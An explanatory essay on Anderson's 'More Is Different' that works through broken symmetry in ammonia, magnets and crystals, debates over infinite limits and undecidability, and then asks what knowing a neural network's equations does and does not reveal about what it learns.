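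For ammonia, ε can come from an electric field. For chiral molecules, it may come from the laws of physics themselves. Physicists discovered in the 1950s that the weak nuclear force isn't mirror-symmetric, though Anderson dismisses the effect as too weak to be important in ordinary matter. Martínez-Gil, Bargueño and Miret-Artés (2024), in *The Interplay between Tunneling and Parity Violation in Chiral Molecules*, explain that the weak force should give the left- and right-handed forms slightly different energies. If the difference were large compared with the tunnelling energy, the two forms would be stationary states, and Hund's paradox would disappear.

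Experimenters haven't detected the difference yet. If it turns out to hold some molecules in place, that would be *explicit* symmetry breaking, in which the laws themselves aren't symmetric, rather than the spontaneous kind Anderson wrote about.

### Ammonia under pressure

The number of molecules has a more direct effect in ammonia gas. At low pressure, ammonia absorbs microwaves at its inversion frequency. That frequency falls as the pressure rises, reaching zero at about 1.7 atmospheres, or about 0.1 atmospheres for ammonia made with deuterium. Jona-Lasinio and colleagues credit Anderson with the idea behind the explanation, that electric forces between neighbouring molecules hold each one in a pyramid. He published it in a short paper in 1949. He left this example out of "More Is Different", although it suits the title better than phosphine does.

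In the model that Jona-Lasinio and colleagues built, each molecule feels the average effect of all the others. If the others lean towards L, the energy of L is slightly lower for this one too. Call the strength of this effect G. It plays the part of ε in the matrix above, except that the molecules supply it to one another. When G is less than A, tunnelling wins, and the gas has one lowest state, in which every molecule is an equal mixture. When G is greater than A there are two lowest states with the same energy, one leaning towards L and the other towards R. Since G grows in proportion to the pressure P, the model predicts

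inversion frequency = (frequency at zero pressure) × √(1 − P/P₀)

with P₀ the pressure at which G equals A. The authors put in measured values for the size, dipole moment and energy gap of the molecules, without adjusting anything to fit, and got P₀ = 1.695 atmospheres for ammonia and 0.111 for the deuterium version.

The agreement is impressive for such a simple model, though the authors say it isn't easy to tell from first principles where the model is valid. Averaging over the neighbours works best when there are many of them. *Classical versus quantum structures* compares the model with calculations for 4, 8 and 12 molecules, and finds that the inversion frequency approaches the model's value as the number of molecules grows.

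### Crystals, magnets and the effect of size

Anderson goes on to "really large, but still inanimate" collections of atoms. In many crystals each repeating unit has a dipole moment, and in some of them, the ferroelectrics, an electric field can reverse it. The crystal has this moment because that is its lowest-energy state, though the reversed state has exactly the same energy. Anderson says the crystal is so large that neither heat nor quantum mechanics could reverse the moment in a time comparable to the age of the universe.

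A simple magnet shows why size matters so much. Physicists often use the *Ising model*, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that can each point up or down. Two neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. Turning every spin over leaves the energy unchanged, so up and down are symmetric. Above a certain temperature, heat scrambles the spins and about half point each way. Below it, most of them line up, though the rules favour neither direction.

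To go from mostly up to mostly down, the magnet has to pass through a stage in which part of it points up and part points down. The two parts meet along a wall, where neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, and the wall adds energy in proportion to its length. Brendel, Barkema and van Beijeren, in *Magnetization reversal times in the 2D Ising model*, simulated this on a grid whose opposite edges connect. Typically a strip of reversed spins formed across the shorter side of the grid, and its two walls wandered apart until they met on the far side and vanished.

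Suppose, then, that a square magnet with L spins on each side needs two walls of length L, and that each unit of wall costs as much as the typical thermal energy of a spin. The barrier is 2L in units of thermal energy, and each attempt to cross it succeeds with a probability of about e^(−2L). If the magnet makes one attempt every 10⁻¹² seconds, the typical wait before it reverses is

10⁻¹² seconds × e^(2L)

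| L | Number of spins | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5×10⁻⁴ seconds |
| 20 | 400 | about 3 days |
| 30 | 900 | about 4 million years |
| 35 | 1,225 | about 80 billion years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7×10⁷⁴ seconds |

The universe is about 4×10¹⁷ seconds old, or 14 billion years. The rules are the same in every row of the table. Over one second, an observer would see the smallest magnet reverse a couple of thousand times and would measure an average magnetisation close to zero, as the symmetry suggests. The same observer would find the largest magnet pointing either up or down, and would have no practical reason ever to mention the other direction.

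The real simulations show the same pattern. Brendel and colleagues measure time in units in which each spin gets, on average, one chance to flip. Slightly below the temperature at which the order disappears, they estimate a reversal time of about 310,000 units for a 16-by-16 grid and about 650 million for a 32-by-32 grid. In most cases, direct simulation agreed with their estimates to within 20 per cent.

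A third grid, 16 by 64, has as many spins as the 32 by 32 one but reverses in about 1.3 million units, roughly 500 times sooner. This is because its walls only have to stretch across the short side. So "more" can't mean just a larger number of parts, since how much each additional part matters depends on how the parts connect.

Ammonia reverses by tunnelling and the magnet by heat, but in both cases the rate is an exponential with a negative exponent, so a modest change in the exponent can make the wait vastly longer. A change of degree can therefore look like a change of kind without any new law. Every wait in the table is still finite, and whether that matters for Anderson's argument is a separate question.

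### What Anderson inferred

One of the three conclusions Anderson draws from his sequence is that symmetry is very important in physics. He defines symmetry as the existence of different viewpoints from which a system looks the same. He suggests that Newton may have been the first to show the power of the idea, by asking whether the matter in his hand obeyed the same laws as the matter in the sky.

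Anderson also concludes that the internal structure of a piece of matter can be unsymmetrical even when its total state is symmetrical. Ammonia's stationary states have no dipole moment, but you need the molecule's pyramidal structure to understand them. He challenges the reader to predict the inversion of ammonia from the laws of quantum mechanics without using the pyramid at any stage, "even though no 'state' ever has that structure".

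The two-by-two matrix shows why this is hard. Its rows are L and R, so whoever wrote it already knew there were two pyramids. The full equation for ammonia describes four nuclei and ten electrons, and nothing in it singles out the height of the nitrogen above the hydrogens as the quantity to watch. Once you have chosen that quantity, the remaining derivation takes a page of algebra.

Software can now find ammonia's pyramid on its own by calculating the energy of many arrangements of the atoms and picking the lowest. Getting to the pyramid therefore no longer takes much inspiration. But the software calculates those energies with the nuclei held still, in arrangements that no stationary state has, so it still goes through the stage Anderson said you couldn't skip.

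The shape a chemist assumes for a molecule still limits what the calculation can show. The ExoMol group, which included Sousa-Silva and colleagues, had earlier computed a list of 16 billion spectral lines of phosphine for studying the atmospheres of hot planets and cool stars. They treated the molecule as a rigid pyramid with an infinitely high barrier to inversion, so no amount of computing would have revealed the inversion. To find it, they had to redo the calculation with the larger symmetry that includes both pyramids.

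Anderson gives the atomic nucleus as another example. Until about 1950, physicists thought of it as a featureless round ball. Then they realised that, although a nucleus never has a dipole moment, it can be shaped like a football or a plate. Turning a perfectly round ball changes nothing, but a football can rotate end over end, which gives it distinctive energy levels that physicists can look for. The idea needed no new laws. Anderson calls it "simply an inspiration" and says it would have been extremely difficult to derive from the laws, partly because three or four or ten particles whirling around each other don't have a definite shape. Physicists recognised the football shape because they already knew how a large football would behave.

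His remaining conclusion is that a really big system doesn't need to have the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and usually has less. The outstanding example is the crystal. The laws stay the same if you shift them by any distance in space, but a crystal stays the same only if you shift it by a whole number of steps from one atom to the next. It has less symmetry than a liquid, even though it looks more orderly. Anderson wrote in 1991 that a large collection of simple objects can "abandon" the symmetries of the forces governing it and exhibit a new one.

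The crystal is one of Anderson's weaker examples against the constructionist, as he more or less admits, because people could work out the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century from observation and some simple reasoning. Superconductivity is a stronger example because its new symmetry was of a kind nobody expected.

### Rigidity

Broken symmetry also explains some everyday behaviour, such as why pushing one end of a ruler moves the other end. This needs explaining, even though it seems obvious, because the atoms at the far end are hundreds of millions of atoms away from your finger and interact only with nearby atoms.

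Picture a row of atoms joined by springs, and let uₙ be the distance that atom number n has moved from its place. The energy stored in the springs is

½k × Σ (uₙ₊₁ − uₙ)²

where k is the stiffness of each spring. If every atom moves by the same amount, all the differences are zero and the energy doesn't change. This is the original symmetry of space, since the whole row can sit anywhere. If one atom moves and its neighbours don't, the energy goes up. The cheapest response to a steady push is therefore for the entire row to move together. Anderson puts it this way: because the parts have lower energy when they keep fixed relationships with one another, the symmetry lets only the body as a whole respond to outside forces. He calls the result "rigidity".

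The same formula accounts for sound. In a wave much longer than the spacing between atoms, neighbouring atoms move by nearly equal amounts, so the wave takes very little energy, and longer waves have lower frequencies. A crystal can vibrate at such low frequencies only because shifting the whole crystal takes no energy. Anderson describes these vibrations as what the broken symmetry leaves behind.

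Anderson also applies the word "rigidity" to superconductors, and credits the physicist Fritz London with noticing this very early. Roughly, the electrons in a superconductor keep a fixed relationship between their quantum waves, so they respond together and an obstacle can't knock just one of them off course. This rigidity lets the current flow without resistance. Anderson remarks that an intelligent being made of gas, living on Jupiter, might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium.

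### Higher stages, and a warning

Anderson then asks whether matter can break the symmetries of space and time more thoroughly than a crystal does, and says that he is speculating.

Anderson suggests that the next stage is a system that is regular but carries information, and his main example is DNA. Its units repeat at a regular spacing, so a cell can read them in order, but the chemical letter in each unit can vary. A line of type and a reel of film have the same structure. He calls this "information-bearing crystallinity" and thinks it essential to life, though he finds it unclear whether life requires any further symmetry breaking. He places functional structure, in which a thing's form serves a purpose, between the plain crystal and the information string.

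Living things also show order in time, such as regular pulses. Anderson says that organisms extract energy from their environment through repeating processes, as engines and generators do, and that they can use regular timing to handle information, as in human speech. He notes that all computing machines also run on timed pulses. Some theories he cites propose a third role, in which the relative timing of pulses controls how cells and organisms grow.

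Anderson goes on to "pile speculation on speculation" by suggesting that the next stage could be specialisation, in which different parts take on different functions, or a hierarchy of parts within parts. By this point his argument depends little on symmetry. Physicists can state exactly how a crystal has less symmetry than a liquid, but nobody has said which symmetry a liver cell breaks by being different from a nerve cell. Anderson recognises this, and suggests that past a certain stage "increasing complication" describes what is happening better than a loss of symmetry does.

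He then warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in the simplest physical and chemical cases and the way it appears in truly complex biological and cultural ones, except that going from the whole to its parts is much easier than going from the parts to the whole. This passage limits what the article can show about brains, economies or language models, but people who quote the article on those subjects rarely include it. The ammonia, sugar and magnet examples each have a symmetry, something that opposes its breaking, and a rate that can be calculated, all of which the later stages lack.

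By 1991 Anderson was listing broken symmetry as one of several ways to get complex behaviour from simple ingredients, along with randomness, chaos and the spontaneous formation of patterns. He was writing for physics departments that had to judge work in unfamiliar fields, including neural networks and learning systems. He welcomed the attempt to connect these fields but was apprehensive, because earlier attempts at a general theory of everything complex, such as General Systems Theory, had been premature and lightweight. He defended "specific, testable schemes" that only occasionally applied to more than one subject. By that standard, anyone who argues from broken symmetry to neural networks has to specify which symmetry of the network breaks and what follows when it does.

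## Whether the argument needs infinitely large systems

Even the magnet with 10,000 spins will reverse eventually, if you wait 7×10⁷⁴ seconds, so its symmetry is broken only for practical purposes. Anderson wanted a stricter sense of broken symmetry. He wrote that in the limit N → ∞, where N is the number of particles, it is "not only convenient but essential" to realise that matter undergoes mathematically sharp phase transitions. He also thought that the shape of a nucleus is rigorously definable only in this limit. To get such behaviour by starting from the laws with a computer, someone would have to do "two impossible things": solve a problem with infinitely many particles, then apply the result to a finite object.

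Magnets have finitely many atoms and neural networks have finitely many weights, so if Anderson's argument holds only for infinite systems, it doesn't apply to them or to any other real system.

### Why a finite magnet has no sharp transition

Physicists calculate how a warm object behaves by giving each possible arrangement of its parts a weight, e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement, T the temperature and k a constant. They add the weights to get a total, Z, and obtain quantities such as magnetisation from how the logarithm of Z changes. Each weight changes smoothly as you vary the temperature or apply a magnetic field. A sum of finitely many smooth terms is smooth, so these quantities can't truly jump in a finite object.

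Physicists took a while to accept this. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) recounts that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of the Dutch physicist van der Waals. Leo Kadanoff later summarised the result as "more is the same; infinitely more is different".

The simplest case is a single spin in a magnetic field. Let h be the strength of the field compared with the jostling from heat. Pointing up has weight e^h and pointing down has weight e^(−h), so the average magnetisation is

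(e^h − e^(−h)) / (e^h + e^(−h)) = tanh h

This climbs smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly down to strongly up. Now take N spins that hold each other so tightly that they always turn together. The weights become e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), and the average is tanh(Nh). In a very weak upward field, h = 0.001, the result depends heavily on N:

| Number of spins | Average magnetisation |
|---|---|
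| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.999999996 |

If the field points down, the values are the same but negative. With 10²⁰ spins, nearly the whole switch from down to up happens while h changes by about 10⁻²⁰. The curve is smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. Real spins don't lock together this rigidly, but their response steepens in the same way as N grows.

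### Butterfield's reconciliation

Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, uses examples like this one to argue that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is new and robust compared with some other set of systems, such as the parts or the smaller versions, and reduction as deducing one theory from another using suitable definitions. The two seem to conflict because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. Butterfield answers that you can take the limit first and then make the deduction. The theory of the infinite magnet implies a sharp jump, but the theory of any finite magnet doesn't, so people who look only at finite magnets conclude that the jump is irreducible.

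He also claims that a weaker version of the new behaviour appears at finite N, and that only this weaker version is physically real. As N grows, the magnetisation curve gets steadily closer to having a jump, though it is continuous for every finite N and discontinuous only for the infinite magnet. The change at infinity looks mysterious if you ask only whether the curve is continuous, and not how close it is to a jump.

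On this view, physicists use the limit because it is convenient and gives answers as accurate as they need. For example, the density of water in a small enough box jumps whenever a molecule enters or leaves. Treating water as continuous removes the jumps and lets physicists use calculus. Butterfield adds that nobody should take the limit literally, because these models leave out gravity and would fail at cosmic sizes, long before N reached infinity.

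New behaviour can also appear as N grows, without any jump at the limit. Butterfield's example is Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel, which has alternating red and black arcs. Whoever spins the wheel may favour some parts of it, and we don't know which. But if the arcs are narrow and the bias varies gradually, neighbouring red and black arcs get almost the same chance, so the probability of red is close to one half. If the probability density changes by at most M per radian, the chances of red and black differ by at most 2π²M/N on a wheel with N arcs. For example, a strongly biased wheel that is most likely to stop at the top and never stops exactly at the bottom might have density (1 + cos x)/2π. With 36 arcs, the difference is at most 0.087, so the chance of red lies between 45.6 and 54.4 per cent. Predicting this requires neither infinitely many arcs nor any knowledge of how the croupier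 spins the wheel.

If boiling is a sharp transition, and only infinite systems can have sharp transitions, then a kettle of water never boils, because it holds a finite number of molecules. Butterfield endorses a proposal by the philosopher Paul Mainwood that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if its infinite counterpart would have a sharp one. The definition can also require the system to be large enough, which rules out four spins in a square. Under this definition a kettle does boil, but the definition still mentions an infinite kettle, so a critic could say that it still depends on the infinite limit.

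### Batterman's case for the limit

In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, the philosopher Robert Batterman (2009) argues that mathematical singularities, the points where smoothness fails, are crucial to understanding at least some emergent features of the world. Elsewhere he argues that understanding real systems requires idealising them as infinite, even though they are finite, and calls this a "manifestly outlandish proposal". He rejects the idea that a smooth curve "approximates" a jump, because the two differ in kind. He has also spoken of real physical discontinuities, though he later admitted that this was sloppy and that he meant a qualitative change in the system.

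His best evidence is *universality*. Near certain phase transitions, materials with very different atoms behave in the same way, and they fall into a small number of classes. Physicists explain this with the *renormalisation group*. They take a grid of spins and replace every three-by-three block with a single spin, chosen by majority vote. They then shrink the new grid back to the original scale, work out what interactions between the new spins would produce it, and repeat. Materials in the same class start with different interactions but end up with the same ones, because the differences fade at each step. The result is a pattern that looks the same at every scale. A finite grid can't have such a pattern because the steps eventually reduce it to a single spin, which takes ten steps for a grid with 59,049 spins on a side.

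The explanation of why the atomic details don't matter refers to something infinite, but the differences fade during the steps, and a large finite grid goes through enough steps for most of them to disappear. Physicists also know where the infinite theory fails. As a material approaches the transition, its spins influence one another over longer distances. When that distance becomes comparable with the size of the sample, the sample stops behaving like an infinite one, and quantities that the theory predicts will become infinite reach tall, narrow peaks instead. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, use the dependence of such effects on size to define a "large but finite" system, and describe phase transitions in it as "incipient singularities".

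I think this evidence favours Butterfield. If smooth curves couldn't usefully approximate jumps, it would be hard to explain why the infinite theory works so well and why it fails where the finite theory predicts it will. A singular limit also doesn't show that an explanation from the parts has failed. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) gives a counterexample, the van der Pol oscillator, which is an equation first used for electrical circuits. It has a singular limit, but its higher-level behaviour can be fully explained in lower-level terms. Batterman is still right that the infinite limit gives physicists a clean definition of a phase transition, and that they used it to understand universality.

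### Finite quantum magnets

Quantum mechanics makes the problem worse. The lowest-energy state of ammonia is an equal mixture of its two pyramids, and the lowest-energy state of a finite quantum magnet is likewise an equal mixture of "all up" and "all down". Butterfield's curve gets closer to a jump as N grows, but the average magnetisation of this state is exactly zero however large the magnet. Only an infinite magnet has separate lowest-energy states for up and down. The finite theory therefore seems to be wrong about real magnets, which are finite, while the infinite theory is right about them.

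Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, tests this against the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when you remove the idealisation. Magnetism is plainly genuine, so either the rule is wrong or the finite theory has been misapplied. Landsman, a mathematical physicist, argues that people have misapplied it by looking only at the lowest-energy state. The next state has almost the same energy, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as e^(−CN), where N is the system's size and C is a constant. When the gap is that small, a tiny asymmetry in the surroundings or the material is enough to tip the magnet one way.

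The formula for ammonia in an outside field shows how fast this happens. The fraction of the full effect that appears is ε/√(A² + ε²), where ε is the strength of the outside influence and A sets the gap. Let A be e^(−N) in some unit of energy, and let ε be one millionth of that unit:

| Number of spins | A | Fraction of full magnetisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5×10⁻⁵ | 0.022 |
| 14 | 8.3×10⁻⁷ | 0.77 |
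| 20 | 2.1×10⁻⁹ | 0.999998 |

Doubling the number of spins takes this magnet from almost symmetrical to almost completely magnetised, and every system in the table is finite. With 100 spins, an influence of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be enough. Mathematicians call the small asymmetry the "flea on the elephant", an idea that *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (2022) traces to work by Jona-Lasinio and colleagues. Landsman concludes that spontaneous symmetry breaking, strictly speaking, doesn't exist, because small systems stay symmetrical, something asymmetrical pushes large ones out of symmetry, and "infinite systems are not there".

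Wallace (2018), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Quantum Systems*, accepts the mathematics but doesn't think it describes what happens in iron. If a weak outside field tipped the iron, the whole bar should line up with it. Instead, iron that cools without a strong field forms separate regions called domains, typically 10⁴ to 10⁶ atoms across, each magnetized in its own direction. Physicists can calculate the size of the domains from the properties of the iron, by balancing the energy of the walls between domains against the magnetic forces between them. For an uneven outside field to explain the domains, it would have to vary over exactly that distance, everywhere, by coincidence.

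Wallace, a philosopher of physics, describes broken symmetry in terms of correlations. If you know nothing about a magnet and measure one of its spins, the chance of "up" is one half whether or not the symmetry is broken, because nothing favours either direction. If the symmetry is broken, you learn from that one measurement which way the other spins in the domain point and will point for a very long time. With unbroken symmetry, you learn nothing about distant spins, or about the same spin later. The probabilities are symmetrical in both cases, but when the symmetry is broken the magnet's possible states divide into two groups that it almost never crosses between. Wallace argues that the same account works in quantum mechanics and passes smoothly into the infinite theory as the system grows.

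The domains are good evidence that Landsman's mechanism does not operate in iron, though it may well operate in other systems, such as ammonia in an electric field. Both explanations rely on an exponential dependence on N, and neither needs N to be infinite.

Landsman concedes that to see a magnet in the finite theory, you have to choose the right quantities to follow, such as the average over all the spins. The finite theory lets you define them, but you pick them out because you already know the large-scale theory. This is the same difficulty with concepts, and it doesn't depend on infinity either.

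### Whether an isolated molecule has a shape

Chemists have had a similar argument about molecules, which are far too small for N → ∞ to be much help. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas used in aerosol sprays, both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. The complete quantum equation for a molecule includes only its particles and the forces between them, so the two substances have the same equation, with nine nuclei and 26 electrons. They are different substances because their atoms are connected differently.

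In *Must a Molecule Have a Shape?* (1978), the chemist R. G. Woolley argued that an isolated molecule in a stationary state has no shape in the chemist's sense. As with ammonia, the stationary states keep the symmetry of the equation. Chemists get a shape only by treating the nuclei as fixed, which assumes a structure from the start. The philosopher Robin Hendry has used such cases to argue for strong emergence in chemistry. He claims that the quantum mechanics of the parts doesn't determine the structure of the whole.

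One reply is that no molecule in a bottle is isolated. In air at ordinary pressure, a molecule collides with others billions of times a second, and these collisions quickly destroy mixtures of different arrangements, as they do for left- and right-handed molecules. The way the chemist made the molecule then determines its arrangement. The equation doesn't contain that history, just as the laws of motion don't contain the size of the Earth's orbit.

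Collisions explain why we never see a mixture of ethanol and ether in one molecule, but they don't explain why a particular molecule ends up as one and not the other. That is the *measurement problem* of quantum mechanics: why a measurement has a single outcome when the theory describes a mixture of several. The philosophers Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that the problem of molecular structure is this same problem. Landsman, working from physics, treats symmetry breaking and measurement as the same puzzle and calls decoherence by the surroundings a "(non) solution" to it. If they are right, the shape of molecules gives no separate support to strong emergence, because it raises a question that physicists face about every object, including a pointer on a dial.

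The misleading idealisation in this case is that the molecule is isolated. Adding the surrounding air removes the mixtures, even though the molecule still has only nine nuclei, so the dispute is not about size either.

### Results that come close to impossibility

Some mathematical results do show that no method can get from the parts to the whole. They rely on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*. Each particular program still either stops or doesn't, and someone may be able to prove which.

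Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook, Álvaro Perales and Michael Nielsen applied this to magnets in *More Really Is Different* (2009). They used cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that are each on or off and all update together by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some simple rules can carry out any computation. They designed Ising magnets in which each layer of spins represents the cells at one moment, and chose the forces so that the lowest-energy arrangement follows the rule from one layer to the next. That arrangement therefore contains the entire history of a computation. Large-scale properties such as the magnetisation depend on the computation's long-run outcome. A general method for deriving those properties from the forces between spins would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

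Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar theorem about quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the energy needed to raise a material out of its lowest energy state. In some materials the gap stays above a fixed amount however large the sample, and in others it shrinks towards zero. The two kinds of material behave very differently at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf constructed flat grids of quantum particles, with the same forces between neighbours everywhere, in which the gap depends on whether a particular program halts. No general method can therefore determine from the forces whether there is a gap. They also showed that for some specific models, the existence of a gap can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

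This is stronger than anything Anderson proved, but both theorems are about infinite grids. On a finite grid you can list every arrangement of the spins and compare their energies. A 10-by-10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to go through but still finite. The quantum case also becomes a finite calculation. Finite systems can still be hard to solve. Computer scientists have shown, for example, that finding the lowest-energy arrangement of certain three-dimensional magnets is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. That result concerns the worst cases as magnets grow without limit, so it implies little about any one magnet.

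The spectral-gap theorem implies that there is no general method for calculating how large a finite grid must be before you can trust the trend in its gap. You could use such a method to decide whether the infinite system has a gap, which the theorem proves is undecidable. In the models used for the proof, the behaviour can look settled at every size you try and then change at a size that nobody could have calculated in advance. These models were designed to do this, and their particles are far more complicated than those in ordinary materials, so the theorem doesn't show that such changes are likely.

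A neural network with a fixed limit on its input is a finite system. If it accepts up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of full length, and a computer can calculate the output for any one of them. Nobody could check every input to find out whether the network ever gives a particular answer, but the question is still decidable. The halting problem can arise if the network is connected to unlimited storage and runs forever, but the same is true of programs in ordinary programming languages, so it isn't specific to AI.

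### What carries over to finite systems

Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay is a good example of a new description that works without an infinite limit. It treats the decay as if four particles met at a single point. In fact, another particle, the W boson, carries the force between them. Luu and Meißner use the theory to illustrate the *separation of scales*. The W boson's mass corresponds to an energy of about 80 GeV, while a typical beta decay releases about a thousandth of a GeV. Corrections to Fermi's theory are roughly the square of the ratio between these energies, or about one part in six billion. At around 100 GeV the theory breaks down, because the W boson's effects are no longer negligible.

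Fermi's description had fewer ingredients than the full theory, and its accuracy came from a ratio of about 80,000 to one. The description of the roulette wheel works in the same way, because the croupier's bias varies slowly compared with the width of an arc. In both cases you can say which details the description ignores, how much error that causes and when the description will fail.

Someone who applies Anderson's argument to a neural network can make this kind of claim if they name a description with far fewer variables than the network has weights and show that it predicts what the network does over some range of conditions. They can't borrow a theorem that no one could ever work out the network's behaviour from its weights. The argument against "it's just next-token prediction" doesn't need such a theorem, since it depends only on the low-level description lacking concepts needed to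 explain the network's behaviour.

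## Why knowing a network's equations does not tell us what it learned

Physicists had to discover the equations behind Anderson's examples, and for years some doubted that the list was complete. Engineers write down a neural network's equations before they train it, so nobody doubts that those are complete. We can therefore use a neural network to directly test Anderson's claim that someone can have all the laws and still not know what follows from them. The test doesn't require broken symmetry or infinite systems.

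### The complete equations

A basic layer of a network computes

h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights and b is a list of further weights, one for each output. If the inputs are 2 and 3, their weights are 0.5 and −1, and b is 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0.

Language models are *transformers*, a design that adds another kind of layer called *attention*, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Each attention *head* works out how much position i should take from every position j it can see:

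score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

share(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (the sum of e^score over all those positions)

output(i) = Σ share(i, j) × V xⱼ

Q, K and V are more tables of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and the same formula with exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. Training then adjusts every weight by gradient descent. Real models add a few more pieces and use refined versions of the update rule, but these are just as explicit.

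Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of deep learning: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since anyone training a network can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient at each step. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of how these ingredients interact. The data is also the only ingredient too large to write out on a page, and nobody has found a simple way to characterise it.

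### Two reconstructions

Someone with all this information might want to work out which abilities a network will have after training, given its architecture, objective and data, or how a trained network does what it does, given its weights.

Predicting what training will produce and explaining how a trained network works are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Companies train networks whose workings nobody can explain, and researchers have explained small networks without having been able to predict what training would produce. The two common dismissals of AI correspond to these two problems. People who say "it's just next-token prediction" infer a network's abilities from its training objective, while people who say "it's just matrix multiplication" infer them from the form of its arithmetic.

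### Why not just run it?

The comparison with physics has an obvious weakness. Nobody can solve the exact quantum equations for a lump of metal, but anyone with enough computers can carry out every step of a network's training and run the result. OpenAI started from simple rules and ended up with ChatGPT. The constructionist hypothesis might therefore hold for AI even if it is false of the universe.

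If "cannot reconstruct" means that the calculation is too long, the phrase doesn't apply to a network that somebody can afford to train. But training produces the network without explaining what it learned. A superconducting metal also follows its equations exactly, but that doesn't explain superconductivity.

Each run of the model also shows only how it responds to one prompt. Someone has to think of an ability before they can test for it, just as someone had to think of temperature before they could find it in Weinberg's mountain of tape.

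*Large Language Models and Emergence* says we need a smaller description that "screens off" the microscopic details. To describe a fluid, for example, you can replace the position and momentum of every molecule with a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. Running a network doesn't provide a smaller description, because it uses every weight. The paper also points out that all engineered software has higher-level descriptions because its designers built it to have them, so the programmer who wrote a calculator can explain how it adds. A trained network doesn't come with such a description, because nobody chose the method it uses.

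The objection that we can just run the network is weakest for a network that doesn't exist yet. The only exact way to find out from the equations what a larger network will do is to train it, and by then it already has the abilities we wanted to predict. That doesn't help someone who needs to know beforehand, for instance to decide whether training it is safe.

Being able to run a network doesn't justify dismissing it as "just" a next-token predictor. Running it is an experiment, and anyone who judges a model this way is relying on the results instead of the label. If we have to run the model to find out what it does, then knowing that it predicts the next token wasn't enough to work that out.

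### What the equations do predict

Theorists can sometimes get results from the equations without a full run. The best-understood case is the *deep linear network*, which has many layers but leaves out the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, so that an input x produces the output abx. Suppose that the right output is sx and that the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then

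L = ½(s − ab)²

If the training steps are very small, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the weights start out equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which has the exact solution

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. The product stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, that gives:

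| Strength of the pattern, s | Time to learn half of it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 |

Simon and colleagues credit the general solution to Saxe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that a deep linear network can split into independent problems like this one. Each problem has its own s, which measures how strongly an input pattern goes with an output pattern. The network learns stronger patterns first, and experiments match the formula.

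This reconstruction of how a network learns succeeds, but it requires inputs and starting weights of a special form. The network is also linear, so multiplying its tables of weights together gives one table, and it can only compute what a single layer could, however many layers it has.

Theorists also use infinite limits, as physicists do, and in doing so they encountered a version of Anderson's problem. They first let the width of the layers grow without bound, using the usual rule for setting the starting weights, and the equations became solvable. But in this limit the individual weights hardly moved during training, and the network's internal representation of its inputs did not change. Real networks do change their internal representations, and this seems essential to most of what they learn. Other theorists then found that scaling the output by 1/width instead of 1/√width gives a different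 infinite limit in which the representations do change. The equations allowed both limits, and theorists knew to prefer the second because they had seen what real networks do.

The second limit turned out to be useful in practice because it shows how to adjust the step size as a network gets wider. Engineers can find a good setting on a small network and use it on a large one.

A few large-scale quantities also follow simple laws. One is the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. With a step size of η, each training step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ), so if λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, that happens when λ is above 20. In networks that use all their training data at every step, the sharpness typically climbs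 to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops there, but they can't explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

The best-known regularity is the *scaling law* for the loss. Within one family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation:

loss = C × N^(−α)

where N is any one of these quantities and C and α are constants. This means that each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor. For example, if the loss is 3.0 for one network and 2.7 for another ten times its size, the law predicts 2.43 at a hundred times the size and 2.19 at a thousand.

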